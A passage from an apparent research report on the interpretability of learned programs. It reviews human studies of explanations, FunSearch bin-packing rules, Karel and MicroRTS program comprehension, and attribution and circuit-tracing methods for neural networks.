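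Researchers can reduce this problem with a more careful layout. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested 1,000 people on decision trees, neural networks and logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability. The tree was an ordinary flow chart. For the other two, the researchers wrote out the calculation step by step, with one page for each layer of the network, so that participants needed only arithmetic. They also asked "what if" questions about changed inputs, which a plain simulation test leaves out.

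Even with a good layout, asking people to calculate a model's output by hand is an odd test. A computer can calculate the output of a network with 71,426 parameters in a fraction of a second without mistakes, and a crash investigator would certainly use one. Hand calculation is a fair test for people who would do it in practice, such as a doctor adding up a risk score at the bedside. For everyone else, it matters only if people who can trace a model are also better at something more useful, such as predicting how it will behave or noticing its mistakes.

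### Predicting what a car will do

An experiment in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) came closer to the second job. The researchers recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a highway. They then saw four eight-second clips and, after each one, chose from five options what the car would do next. Afterwards they answered the same four questions with an explanation of the car's policy. Depending on the group, the explanation was a decision tree, the same logic as "if … else" code, a prose description, or a simplified and indented version of the prose.

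Participants in this study had to judge the other cars' positions and speeds from the clip, without being given the numbers, and then find the rule in the policy that applied, much as a passenger would.

The researchers estimated that people with the tree got over one more question right, out of four, than people with either version of the prose. They also computed a score that gave more weight to confident answers and subtracted what people had achieved without an explanation. People scored higher on this measure with either the tree or the code than with the simplified prose. However, people who reported little experience with computing did better with the simplified prose than with the tree or the code. Some of them found the code discouraging, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task.

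The code and the tree contained the same rules, so whether a policy is readable depends on its format and its audience. A program that its programmers find clear may be the worst choice for a patient or a passenger.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. They rated the simplified prose as more useful than the tree, but they made more correct predictions overall with the tree.

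Everyone received some explanation the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the clips again. The comparison between formats is still sound, but it does not show how much any of them helped compared with no explanation. The study also had no group with a neural network.

### Learning from the program

To meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, a program must also teach people something. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2018. They found that people who had studied a learned logic program classified new examples more accurately than people who had studied only the examples it was learned from.

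Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as the difference between these two groups' average accuracy. A negative effect means the explanation did harm. They wanted to know whether learned rules would also help in a game, where a player must think about later moves as well as the present one.

Ai and colleagues first tried noughts and crosses with three groups: students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Mechanical Turk. They found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game. Two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and each territory has symbols for one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.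 The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise it.

Their program learned strategies for winning in one, two or three moves. A "pair" means that a player holds two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free. In plain English, the strategies are:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a winning set.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
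- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that once your opponent has blocked it you can win in two.

Participants answered 15 questions asking for the best move. They then trained on nine positions, and everyone saw which move was right. One group also received explanations based on the learned program, which used words and pictures to show why one move worked and the other did not. Finally, everyone answered rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 questions. The main analysis covers 58 of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 in each group. Ai and colleagues picked people whose first scores were close to average, to exclude those who had little left to learn and those who could not handle the interface.

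The explanations made no difference to how well people found wins in one move, helped them find wins in two (p = 0.028), and made them worse at finding wins in three (p = 0.005).

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for help. Ai and colleagues accepted any result with p below 0.05, but they tested three kinds of question, which gave them three chances of a fluke. A common and rather strict correction divides the threshold by three, to 0.017, and at that level only the harm remains significant.

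Even people who chose good moves could seldom say why. Thirty of the Mechanical Turk workers also described their strategies in writing. For wins in two moves, only 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations listed every part of the strategy in the right order, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. Better performance is therefore not enough for a reader who must justify a decision to someone else.

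### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that a "cognitive window" with two limits explains why the same kind of rule helped in one case and did harm in another.

One limit is on how much of a program people can take in. Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone searching through all the programs that could be correct. If there are m templates for a rule, p predicates (properties or relations that a rule can mention) and at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with n rules is:

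m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)

For the Island Game, Ai and colleagues use four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, so a rule can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules and about a million with four. The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, and there are about 34 billion possible programs of that length. From the written descriptions, Ai and colleagues estimate that the Mechanical Turk workers could handle two rules and a small group of university students four. People given more rules than they can handle learn only part of the strategy, and may then play worse than if they had worked out their own.

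The other limit is on how much effort the program takes to use. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols a person must handle at each step. A board with nine cells counts as ten symbols, one for each cell and one for the board itself. They predict that an explanation will help only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem from the rules of the game alone. The rule for winning in one move fails this test, since it amounts to "make the winning move". But counting pairs saves effort when a win is two moves away, because the player no longer has to imagine every reply.

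This account fits the results and sounds plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai and colleagues set the first limit using participants in the same experiment it was meant to explain, and had only three strategies to fit. The formula also treats all rules of the same form as equally hard, though a rule about something familiar is surely easier to learn than one about an abstract relation. A hospital could not use the formula to calculate how many rules its doctors can handle. Still, the account gives researchers a reason to test short programs against longer, more accurate ones, and to check whether a program saves its readers any work.

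### Teaching the parts in order

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, it should help to teach a long program in pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* describes a test of this with merge sort, a computer method that puts a list in order by sorting small groups and then merging them into larger ones. The 124 participants arranged fruits by weight, using only a balance that compared two at a time. In one task they merged two rows that were already in order, and in the other they sorted a jumbled row. Some learned merging first and others learned sorting first. About half of each group received explanations of merging based on a learned program.

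The researchers analysed 79 people with near-average scores on a short reasoning test. Those who had learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on how well people merged or sorted.

The researchers had predicted this result for merging from the cognitive window, because the learned program was no easier to follow than the simplest solution. Their correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards would be. But the experiment compared 40 people who received explanations with 39 who didn't, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

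The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with the steps of known sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first, 10 per cent of final-test attempts resembled merge sort in the group without explanations, but only 2.5 per cent did in the group with them, although merging is the central step of merge sort. Between training and test, the group with explanations shifted most towards quick sort, another efficient method. The explanations may have affected how people sorted, but they did not lead them to merge sort, which the lessons were built around.

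The designers of a learned program can control the order in which people learn it. If the program has separate, named parts, people can learn one part at a time, and this experiment suggests that it is worth starting with the simplest. A single formula with twelve weights has no simpler part to teach first.

### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game, people wrote the templates that turned the learned rules into explanations. An expert has to do this for every new task, so it would be convenient to have an LLM write the explanations instead. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested a system that does this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, where the task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best first test is the one that divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, for instance, a test that leaves four whatever the result is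 better than one that may leave seven.

A logic-learning system produced the strategy as a program. Two LLMs trained on code described what each part did, another LLM combined the descriptions into an explanation, and three LLMs graded the results. The researchers then checked the highest-rated explanations and chose which to use.

The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 received no explanation, 62 received the LLMs' explanations, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All of them practised on circuits, then had to choose the most informative test in three tasks where the same strategy works: circuits, a system of water pipes with a clog, and a search for a number in an ordered list. In the preregistered analysis across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

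The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, the experts' short explanations led to better choices in the circuit task than no explanation (p = 0.046) or the LLMs' longer ones (p = 0.038). The LLMs' explanations were no better than none. This fits the idea that an explanation should be short compared with the problem, but the analysis was not planned in advance and had fewer than 20 people per group on average, so the result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

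The most worrying result is that the LLM judges consistently graded the LLMs' explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier experiments, including templates that had helped people with the Island Game. The judges also gave high grades to explanations of one task that left out the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the researchers had to catch. Ai and colleagues used LLMs from early 2025, and newer ones may well explain better, but a high grade from another LLM is still not evidence that people will learn anything.

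Developers already use LLMs to summarise the code of learned programs, as Hu and colleagues did with ChatGPT. A reader who cannot follow the code has no way to notice if the summary is wrong.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

In medicine or driving, the most important job of someone reading a learned program may be to notice a mistake before it does harm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can do this in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. The models always behaved the same way, and the researchers changed only the number of inputs and whether people could see how the model worked. This is a cleaner comparison than one between a decision tree and a neural network, which may also make different predictions.

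People who saw the inside of a model with few inputs were better at working out its predictions, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the likely reason. Someone focused on a model's coefficients may be less likely to notice what is unusual about the case.

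So the same change that made people better at the first job made them worse at the third. Researchers who test hand calculation therefore can't assume that the other benefits will follow. The ICCT study, for example, contains no evidence on whether its tree would help a safety driver spot a dangerous command or distract her from the road.

However, the result concerns correcting individual bad predictions, which is different from finding a fault in the model itself. A doctor reading the pneumonia model that Lipton recalls can object to how it uses asthma before it makes any predictions for her patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people who had to use predictions one after another, which leaves less time and attention for the model as a whole.

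It may therefore be better to have specialists study the program before a hospital adopts it than to print it beside every prediction. The treating doctor could then see the prediction and perhaps a warning when a patient is unlike those in the data. This arrangement is a guess and would need its own test.

### Designing a test for a real model

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and none of the experiments tested doctors or safety engineers on their own work. Participants also didn't have to edit a program or contest its decisions, so the experiments didn't test the fourth job. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can use a particular learned program will probably have to test this itself.

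If a rule list recommends which pneumonia patients can safely go home, the test participants should be the doctors who will use it, because the highway experiment found that the best format depended on experience. If technical staff will also maintain the program, they need a separate test with a different task.

The natural task for the doctors is to make decisions about real past patients whose outcomes are known. Each doctor first decides without the program, then sees its recommendation and makes a final decision. Some of the cases should be ones the program got wrong. The hospital should count how many of these mistakes the doctors correct and how often they overrule good advice, since a doctor who rejects all of the program's advice will catch every mistake. A suitable task for the maintenance staff is to change how the program treats asthma and then predict which other patients will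 get a different recommendation. They should be free to run the program as often as they like, as they would at work.

The control group should see the same recommendations without the rules. Any difference between the groups then comes from being able to read the program, not from the quality of the model. A third group could receive an expert's short explanation, as in the circuit experiment, to show whether the program's own text is better than a good summary. If the hospital is choosing between the program and a neural network, the people examining the network should get the best tools available, because comparing a tidy rule list with a page of raw weights would repeat the weakness of the early studies.

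The hospital should assign people to groups at random and vary the order of the cases, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones. Testing ability beforehand makes it easier to check that the groups are equally skilled. The sorting experiment used general reasoning puzzles for this, because a pre-test with sorting would have taught people the task. The hospital should also write down its main analysis and its reasons for excluding people before it sees any results. Otherwise it may rely on a subgroup that happened to do well.

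The number of participants depends on how small a difference matters. To compare the average scores of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). With this many people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. A large difference of 0.8 takes 25 people per group, a medium one of 0.5 takes 64, and a small one of 0.3 takes 178. With 29 per group, the Island Game experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.74 or more. Small experiments like this also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only unusually large differences reach the threshold.

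Testing whether doctors catch mistakes takes even more people, because a realistic test cannot contain many mistakes. Suppose that doctors who see only the recommendations correct half of the program's mistakes, and the hospital wants to know whether reading the rules raises this to 60 per cent. If every decision were independent, each group would need to judge about 385 wrong recommendations. Each doctor might see 50 patients, with wrong recommendations for five of them, since many more would make the doctors suspicious. Each group would then need 77 doctors.

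But decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because a careful doctor will catch more of the mistakes than a hurried one. If each doctor makes five decisions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of doctors needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to 108 per group, which is more than most hospitals could recruit.

A study needs fewer doctors if each one works both with and without the rules, on different patients. Each doctor is then compared with herself, so differences in skill matter less. But a doctor who has read the rules cannot forget them, so she would have to work without them first. The hospital then could not tell the effect of reading the rules from the effects of practice and fatigue.

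## Readable code that people still do not understand

A person can know what every line of a program does and still not know how the program will behave or why it works. The best-documented examples come from bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-sized bins as possible. In the online version, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. The usual rule, BestFit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it.

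FunSearch, the system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites short functions, found bin-packing rules that use fewer bins than BestFit. Each rule scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analyzes two of these rules, c12 and c14.

### A rule that gives up its secret

Rule c12 is for bins that hold 150 and items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100. It considers only the gap, meaning the space that would remain in a bin after adding the item:

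```
if gap <= 2:         score 4
else if gap <= 3:    score 3
else if gap <= 5:    score 2
else if gap <= 7:    score 1
else if gap <= 9:    score 0.9
else if gap <= 12:   score 0.95
else if gap <= 15:   score 0.97
else if gap <= 18:   score 0.98
else if gap <= 20:   score 0.98
else if gap <= 21:   score 0.98
else:                score 0.99
```

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives. A bin with 45 left would have a gap of 5, so it scores 2. A bin with 55 left would have a gap of 15 and scores 0.97. An empty bin would have a gap of 110 and scores 0.99. The item therefore goes into a bin with 45 left if there is one. It never goes into a bin with 55 left, because an empty bin is always available and scores higher. The same is true of any bin where the gap would be more than 7 and at most 21.

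This makes half of the code redundant. Herrmann and Pallez point out that removing the five tests from 9 to 20 would not change any decision. The differences between the scores from 0.9 to 0.98 therefore never matter, though a reader could mistake them for a careful ranking of preferences.

Nothing in the code shows why the rule works. No item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 left can never take another one. Putting the item of 40 into the bin with 55 left would therefore waste 15, whereas leaving that bin open keeps the space for a better-fitting item that may come later. This helps only if many more items are coming. With 500 items, c12 uses about 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit, but with fewer than 90 it does worse on average. Someone with only the code could work out every decision correctly and still not know that the rule is a poor choice for a small batch, or for a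 warehouse that has started to receive items of size 10.

Still, c12 is a fair success for readable code, because an expert can find its two important numbers, 7 and 21, by reading it.

### A rule whose threshold is nowhere in the code

Rule c14 is for bins that hold 100 and items that average about 40, with few small ones. It is shorter than c12, and with plain names it amounts to this:

```
score = (space - 100)^2 / item + space^2 / item^2 + space^2 / item^3
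if space > item: score = -score
final score = score - (score of the previous bin in the list)
```

A reader can understand the first two lines with some effort. The formula gives nearly full bins a high score and nearly empty ones a low score. The second line then makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. If the code ended there, c14 would put each item in a bin it fits exactly, if there were one, and otherwise open a new bin.

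This reading fails because the third line makes each bin's score depend on the bin before it, except for the first bin in the list, which keeps its score. The table shows what happens to an item of size 40 when there are two partly filled bins, with 50 and 70 left, followed by an empty bin.

| Bins in order (space left) | Score before the last line | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −64.1 | −64.1 |
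| 70 | −25.6 | **38.5** |
| 100 (empty) | −6.4 | 19.2 |
| *The same bins, first two swapped:* | | |
| 70 | −25.6 | −25.6 |
| 50 | −64.1 | −38.5 |
| 100 (empty) | −6.4 | **57.7** |

The item joins the bin with 70 left when the bins are listed in the first order, but goes into a new bin when they are listed in the second. The bins are interchangeable, so their order should not matter for packing, and a reader who understands the packing problem would have no reason to expect this difference.

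Herrmann and Pallez write that interpretation from the code alone ends at this line. To get further, they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of WorstFit, a rule that uses the emptiest of the bins already in use. The two mostly agreed, except that c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit did not. It tended to do so when the emptiest bin in use would have been left with a gap of less than about 20. So c14 roughly uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise the emptiest bin if the gap would be more than 20, and otherwise a new bin. The number 20 determines most of what the rule does but does not appear in the code. c14 also departs from this summary in places. In the second half of the table, for example, it opens a new bin although the bin with 70 left would have had a gap of 30.

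Comments do not necessarily help either. Herrmann and Pallez also print a rule for the same items from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, which evolves English descriptions along with the code. The rule's variables have sensible names, and one line has the comment "to penalize large bins". That line adds 0.8 to the score of a bin whose gap is more than three times the size of the item, and 0.3 to the score of any other bin. Since the highest score wins, the line favors large bins instead of penalizing them.

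### Easier to read than what?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. This comparison is reasonable for their mathematical results, since a few lines of code generate one of the sets they found, which contains 237,984 vectors. In bin packing, however, the natural comparison for c14 is BestFit, which takes one sentence to explain, because nobody would pack bins with a list of numbers.

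Herrmann and Pallez apply a stricter standard, under which a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. They argue that somebody who read c14 or the Evolution of Heuristics rule could not have predicted that it would beat BestFit. This standard is open to dispute, since anyone with a calculator can work out where c14 will put an item, which makes it simulatable in Lipton's sense. The verdict also reflects the experience of two experts, who did not test other readers. Hundreds of papers had cited FunSearch by October 2025, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in its packing rules. Later teams evolved new rules instead.

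What they offer in place of c12 and c14 is a rule with two thresholds, a and b:

```
if some bin would have a gap of at most a: use the fullest such bin
otherwise, if some bin would have a gap of at least b: use the first such bin
otherwise: open a new bin
```

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule needs 0.71 per cent fewer bins on average than c12 on the items for which FunSearch evolved c12. A version that picks the emptiest bin in the second line, with thresholds of 1 and 21, beats c14 by 0.12 per cent. These margins are small, but even matching c14 would have shown that its odd formula and its dependence on neighbouring bins were unnecessary. Finding good thresholds takes a few minutes on a laptop. Different item sizes need different thresholds, but a reader knows what the thresholds are for and that the approach will fail when small items are common or there are few items.

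FunSearch's defenders can reply that the system is meant to be used this way. The search proposes a program, and researchers study it and find something better. Herrmann and Pallez concede this, and also that knowing BestFit could be beaten probably helped them. The readability of the code helped with c12, but they say their work on c14 was no different from studying a black box.

Mathematics provides better evidence that readable code can help people. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a program that builds admissible sets, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. The program raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When they read the code, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates of each vector as four groups of three. They checked that the set had the corresponding symmetry, then searched only among sets with such symmetries.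 This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after they had read the program. A first-hand account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits the smaller search space with the rapid progress.

Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, report a similar success with bin packing itself. They looked for sets of items that BestFit packs badly when the items arrive in random order. An ordinary numerical search found 13 items, with sizes such as 0.021, 0.306 and 0.540, for which BestFit uses 1.478 times as many bins as necessary. FunSearch reached 1.497 with a program that produced several copies of a few sizes. The researchers simplified the program until only two sizes remained, for example six items of one sixth and seven of one seventh. These fill two bins exactly if each size has its own bin, but any bin that mixes them has space left over, so BestFit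 usually needs a third. With more and smaller items of this kind, the ratio approaches 1.5. The highest ratio previously proven was 1.3. The 13 items from the numerical search were nearly as bad for BestFit, but their sizes had no pattern that the researchers could extend.

Nikoleit and colleagues say that some of the other programs relied on hard-coded constants and offered little insight. A mathematician can discard such programs, because she needs only one good idea from one program and can forget the code once she has a proof. But the person responsible for a program that is making decisions has to understand even the parts that offer no insight.

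### Matching programs to videos

Two experts and a handful of packing rules provide limited evidence about readers in general. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis tested more people and more programs in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, recruiting 93 people through the mailing lists of two computing departments. Of these, 60 read programs for MicroRTS, a simple war game, and 33 read programs for Karel, a grid robot with a language designed for teaching beginners. After a tutorial, participants rated how interpretable each program was from 1 to 5, then watched several videos and chose the one that showed the program's behaviour.

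The researchers wanted to know whether LLMs could replace such studies, so they also gave each program a score. GPT-4 receives the program and describes its behaviour in plain English, without jargon or line-by-line instructions. Another copy checks that the description follows these rules. A further copy sees only the description and the definition of the language, and tries to rebuild the program. The score is the share of situations in which the original and the rebuilt program choose the same action, averaged over several runs. These are the results for Karel:

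| Program | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video | Rebuilding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 5 | 4.3 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Maze | 7 | 4.0 | 69% | 0.63 |
| FourCorners | 12 | 2.9 | 56% | 0.01 |
| Seeder | 12 | 2.5 | 66% | 0.02 |
| TopOff | 14 | 3.1 | 31% | 0.05 |

Bashir and colleagues do not give the number of videos per question, so the percentages are hard to judge. If there were four, people who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time, and the result for TopOff, which has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, would be indistinguishable from guessing. Some of the higher figures may also overstate how well people understood the programs, because a few participants said they could easily rule out some of the videos for Seeder.

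Even so, a result of 31 per cent is striking for a program of 14 lines, written in a language for beginners and read by people who mostly knew how to program. In TopOff, the robot starts in the bottom left corner, some squares of the bottom row have markers on them, and its job is to put a second marker on top of each. With simpler punctuation, the program is:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if markersPresent:
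        while rightIsClear:
            move
            move
        putMarker
        while not leftIsClear:
            turnLeft
            move
            turnLeft
            move
            turnRight
    move
```

Every instruction is plain English. The two complicated-looking inner loops never run, because their conditions are always false: as the robot travels along the bottom row, the wall is on its right and open floor is on its left. Deleting nine of the 14 lines would leave a program that walks the robot along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one. People understood this program least of the five, though it does one of the simplest jobs. To see how simple it is, a reader has to track the robot's position and direction, using information that is in the task rather than the code.

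TopOff and c12 both contain useless code. An automatic search tends to leave such code in if it does no harm, and readers waste effort on it because they expect code to have a purpose. The MicroRTS half of the study tested this by padding two programs with useless code, from 11 lines to 23. The average rating fell from 3.9 for both to 3.4 for one and 3.2 for the other. The share of correct answers also fell, from 56 to 49 per cent and from 59 to 40 per cent, though with this many participants those two drops could be due to chance.

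Deleting useless code makes programs shorter, but length alone is a poor guide to how hard a program is to understand. Bashir and colleagues also looked at winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. One entry lists the subsets of a set in nine lines, half as many as a clear program that does the same thing, but hardly anyone could follow it.

The rebuilding score separates the two easy Karel programs from the three hard ones, but it does little more. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its correlations with correct answers were only 0.20 and 0.13. FourCorners scores almost zero, although more than half of the participants recognised its behaviour. The score did work better than asking GPT-4 to rate the programs directly, which produced ratings almost unrelated to what people thought or understood. A better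 LLM would presumably rebuild more of the programs, which would raise the score without changing what people can follow.

### Trees that are networks in another notation

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) remark in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same score, that a neural network is itself a program, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes. For one popular kind of learned program, this is literally true.

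An oblique decision tree tests weighted sums of several inputs instead of one input at a time. The sketch that Verma and colleagues used for their racing car allows such tests. In a ReLU network, such as the twelve-weight CartPole network at the start of this report, each unit outputs a weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, shows how to rewrite any such network as an oblique tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The tree tests whether each unit's weighted sum is above zero, one unit at a time. These tests determine which units output zero and which output their weighted sum, so the network reduces to a single weighted sum at the end of each branch.

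The CartPole network has three units, so its tree is three questions deep and has eight branches. Two of them are:

```
if  0.8*s + 0.3*v + 2.0 > 0      (unit a is on)
and -0.5*s + 0.9*v + 1.5 > 0     (unit b is on)
and  0.4*s - 1.0*v + 2.0 > 0     (unit c is on)
then push left if 2.0*s - 2.0*v > 0, otherwise right

if unit a is off, and b and c are on
then push left if 1.2*s - 2.3*v - 2.0 > 0, otherwise right
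```

The translation helps with a network this small, because it shows what replaces the usual comparison of s with v when unit a switches off. But each extra unit doubles the number of branches, so twenty units give more than a million. For a network with 1,800 units, the number of nodes in the racing network's three layers, the number of branches would be 542 digits long. Many of those branches could never occur, but there would still be too many left for anyone to read.

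A program in "if … then" form is not necessarily interpretable. Anyone who counts all oblique trees as interpretable because of how they look must also count ReLU networks as interpretable. Bashir and colleagues expect that most people with general programming experience would find such trees uninterpretable, though experts may understand small ones with few inputs per question. They did not test this. Orfanos found that his method was competitive with other ways of learning programs when the trees were small, and better on almost every control task when they could be longer. This gives developers a reason to choose trees that are harder to read.

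### Opaque parts inside clear programs

A short, tidy program can also be hard to understand because its inputs come from a neural network. Besides the exact translation, Orfanos describes a method that feeds the outputs of a network's hidden units into an ordinary decision tree as extra inputs. Each question in the tree compares a single quantity with a threshold, as in the most readable trees. But the quantity may be "hidden unit 7", a weighted sum that has no name because nobody chose it. Like the tree that tests raw pixels, this tree is easy to run, but a reader cannot tell what its questions mean.

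Neurosymbolic programs do this on purpose, by handing some steps to neural networks. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, argue that such steps inevitably make a program uninterpretable, and that banning them leaves experts to design every operation by hand. They instead make each step a question in ordinary English, which an LLM answers about the input, and the answer decides which branch of a tree to follow. They tested this on pictures of creatures from a video game that was too new to be in the LLMs' training data. The learned program named 95.7 per cent of the creatures correctly, and people who applied the same written rules named 90.4 per cent correctly. With a rival method, in which each question compares the picture with a sample patch from another image, the model scored 84.3 per cent and people scored 72.7 per cent.

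This is good evidence that people can learn the rules, but it does not explain how the LLM answers the questions in them. If a rule depends on whether a creature has wings, a person can check the LLM's answer by looking at the picture, whereas nobody can check the value of a hidden unit that way. But the person still cannot tell from the rule or the check which pictures will fool the LLM. Similarly, an investigator could not use a readable braking rule to find out why the network that detects pedestrians had missed one.

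Sometimes the language itself is hard to understand. MicroRTS programs often put one loop inside another, and a programmer would naturally assume that the inner instructions run many times. But a unit keeps the first order it receives and ignores later ones, so the inner loop mainly gives its orders priority. Instructions that a unit cannot carry out have no effect. Bashir and colleagues explained this in a tutorial and walked participants through an example first. Without that help, a reader would misunderstand the program despite knowing what each word means.

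### Leaving the explanation to a language model

An obvious reply to these problems is that people no longer need to read the code, because an LLM can read it for them. GPT-4 could not do this reliably. In one run, its description of the Maze program was good enough to rebuild the program perfectly, but over repeated runs the rebuilt programs agreed with the original only 63 per cent of the time. For the three longest Karel programs, of 12 to 14 lines, they almost never did. Today's LLMs are far better with code, and would probably spot at once that the inner loops of TopOff never run.

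People who cannot follow the code cannot check an explanation of it either, so they have to take it on trust. Having a second LLM rebuild the program from the explanation can expose some errors, since a false or incomplete explanation should produce a program that behaves differently, but it can also miss them. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, GPT-4 explained a ten-line MicroRTS program as building a barracks near the enemy, "effectively establishing a forward base". The code actually tells a worker to build on the neighbouring square that faces the enemy, which may well be next to the player's own base. The rebuilt program still behaved exactly like the original, because the second LLM turned the phrase about the enemy's direction back into the correct instruction. A human player reading the same explanation would have misunderstood the strategy.

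It is safer to ask the LLM for claims that a reader can test by running the program. For example, a reader can test the claim "These nine lines never run" by deleting the lines, running both versions from many starting positions and checking whether the robot ever behaves differently. For c12 the test can cover every case, because there are only 131 possible gaps, from 0 to 130. Nikoleit and colleagues did much the same when they removed parts of a program and kept the shorter version if its score did not fall. The reader then relies on runs that anyone can repeat rather than on the LLM. A program that drives a car faces far too many situations to test them all, so a claim that held in every situation tried may still fail in the next.

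## What can be learned by inspecting a neural network

Anyone who has a neural network can run it as often as they like, as they could a program, and can record every weight and intermediate result. These numbers mean little by themselves, so how much more interpretable a learned program is depends on what people can learn about a network with good tools. Those tools have improved a good deal since 2024.

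### Which inputs moved the output

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one particular output. A simple method is to replace one input at a time with a neutral value, called the baseline, and record how much the output changes. When the twelve-weight CartPole network receives 0.5 for the sum of cart positions and 0.2 for the pole velocity, its final sum is 0.60 and the cart goes left. With a baseline of zero, replacing the position sum lowers the final sum by 1.0, and replacing the velocity raises it by 0.4. Position therefore scores 1.0 and velocity −0.4, which suggests that the cart went left because it was to the right of centre.

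With a baseline of 1 for both inputs, the cart's position gets a score of −1.0 and the pole's velocity gets 1.6, so the cart apparently went left because of the pole. Both explanations are correct, but one compares this moment with a centred cart and a still pole, and the other compares it with a cart further to the right and a pole swinging faster to the right. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which comparison was used.

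Attribution is harder in larger networks, where the effect of one input usually depends on the others. SHAP, a popular method, deals with this by averaging an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs.

Researchers commonly test whether the scores reflect what the network does by removing the inputs with the highest scores and measuring how far the prediction drops, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. A network needs a value for every input, so they replace each removed input with a baseline value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline strongly affects which attribution method does best on such a test. On tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no method that was best in all conditions.

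*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more direct test, using 116 features inside a language model instead of its inputs. The researchers changed each feature and measured the effect on the output. In the simpler of two settings, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects (1 would be perfect) and no detectable correlation with their direction. The weights of a linear model fitted to the same features had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Attribution scores can suggest where to look, but they are weak evidence of why a network produced an output unless somebody has tested them on that network.

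### Tracing a language model's steps

Attribution to inputs leaves out everything that happens between input and output. In the CartPole network, these steps are easy to add by multiplying each unit's value by its weight. Unit a contributes 2.46 to the final sum, b contributes −2.86 and c contributes 1.00, for a total of 0.60. This account is complete, but a, b and c don't stand for anything a person would recognise. Units in large networks are even harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated features.

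Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed a way around this, which they applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their method is called circuit tracing:

1. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute, using 30 million internal features of which only a few are active at a time.
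2. Look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature drives the others. As in the CartPole example, this is the feature's value multiplied by a weight. Add error terms for whatever the second network fails to reproduce.
4. Delete the features that hardly affect the answer, and group the rest by meaning.
5. Suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check that its output changes as the diagram predicts.

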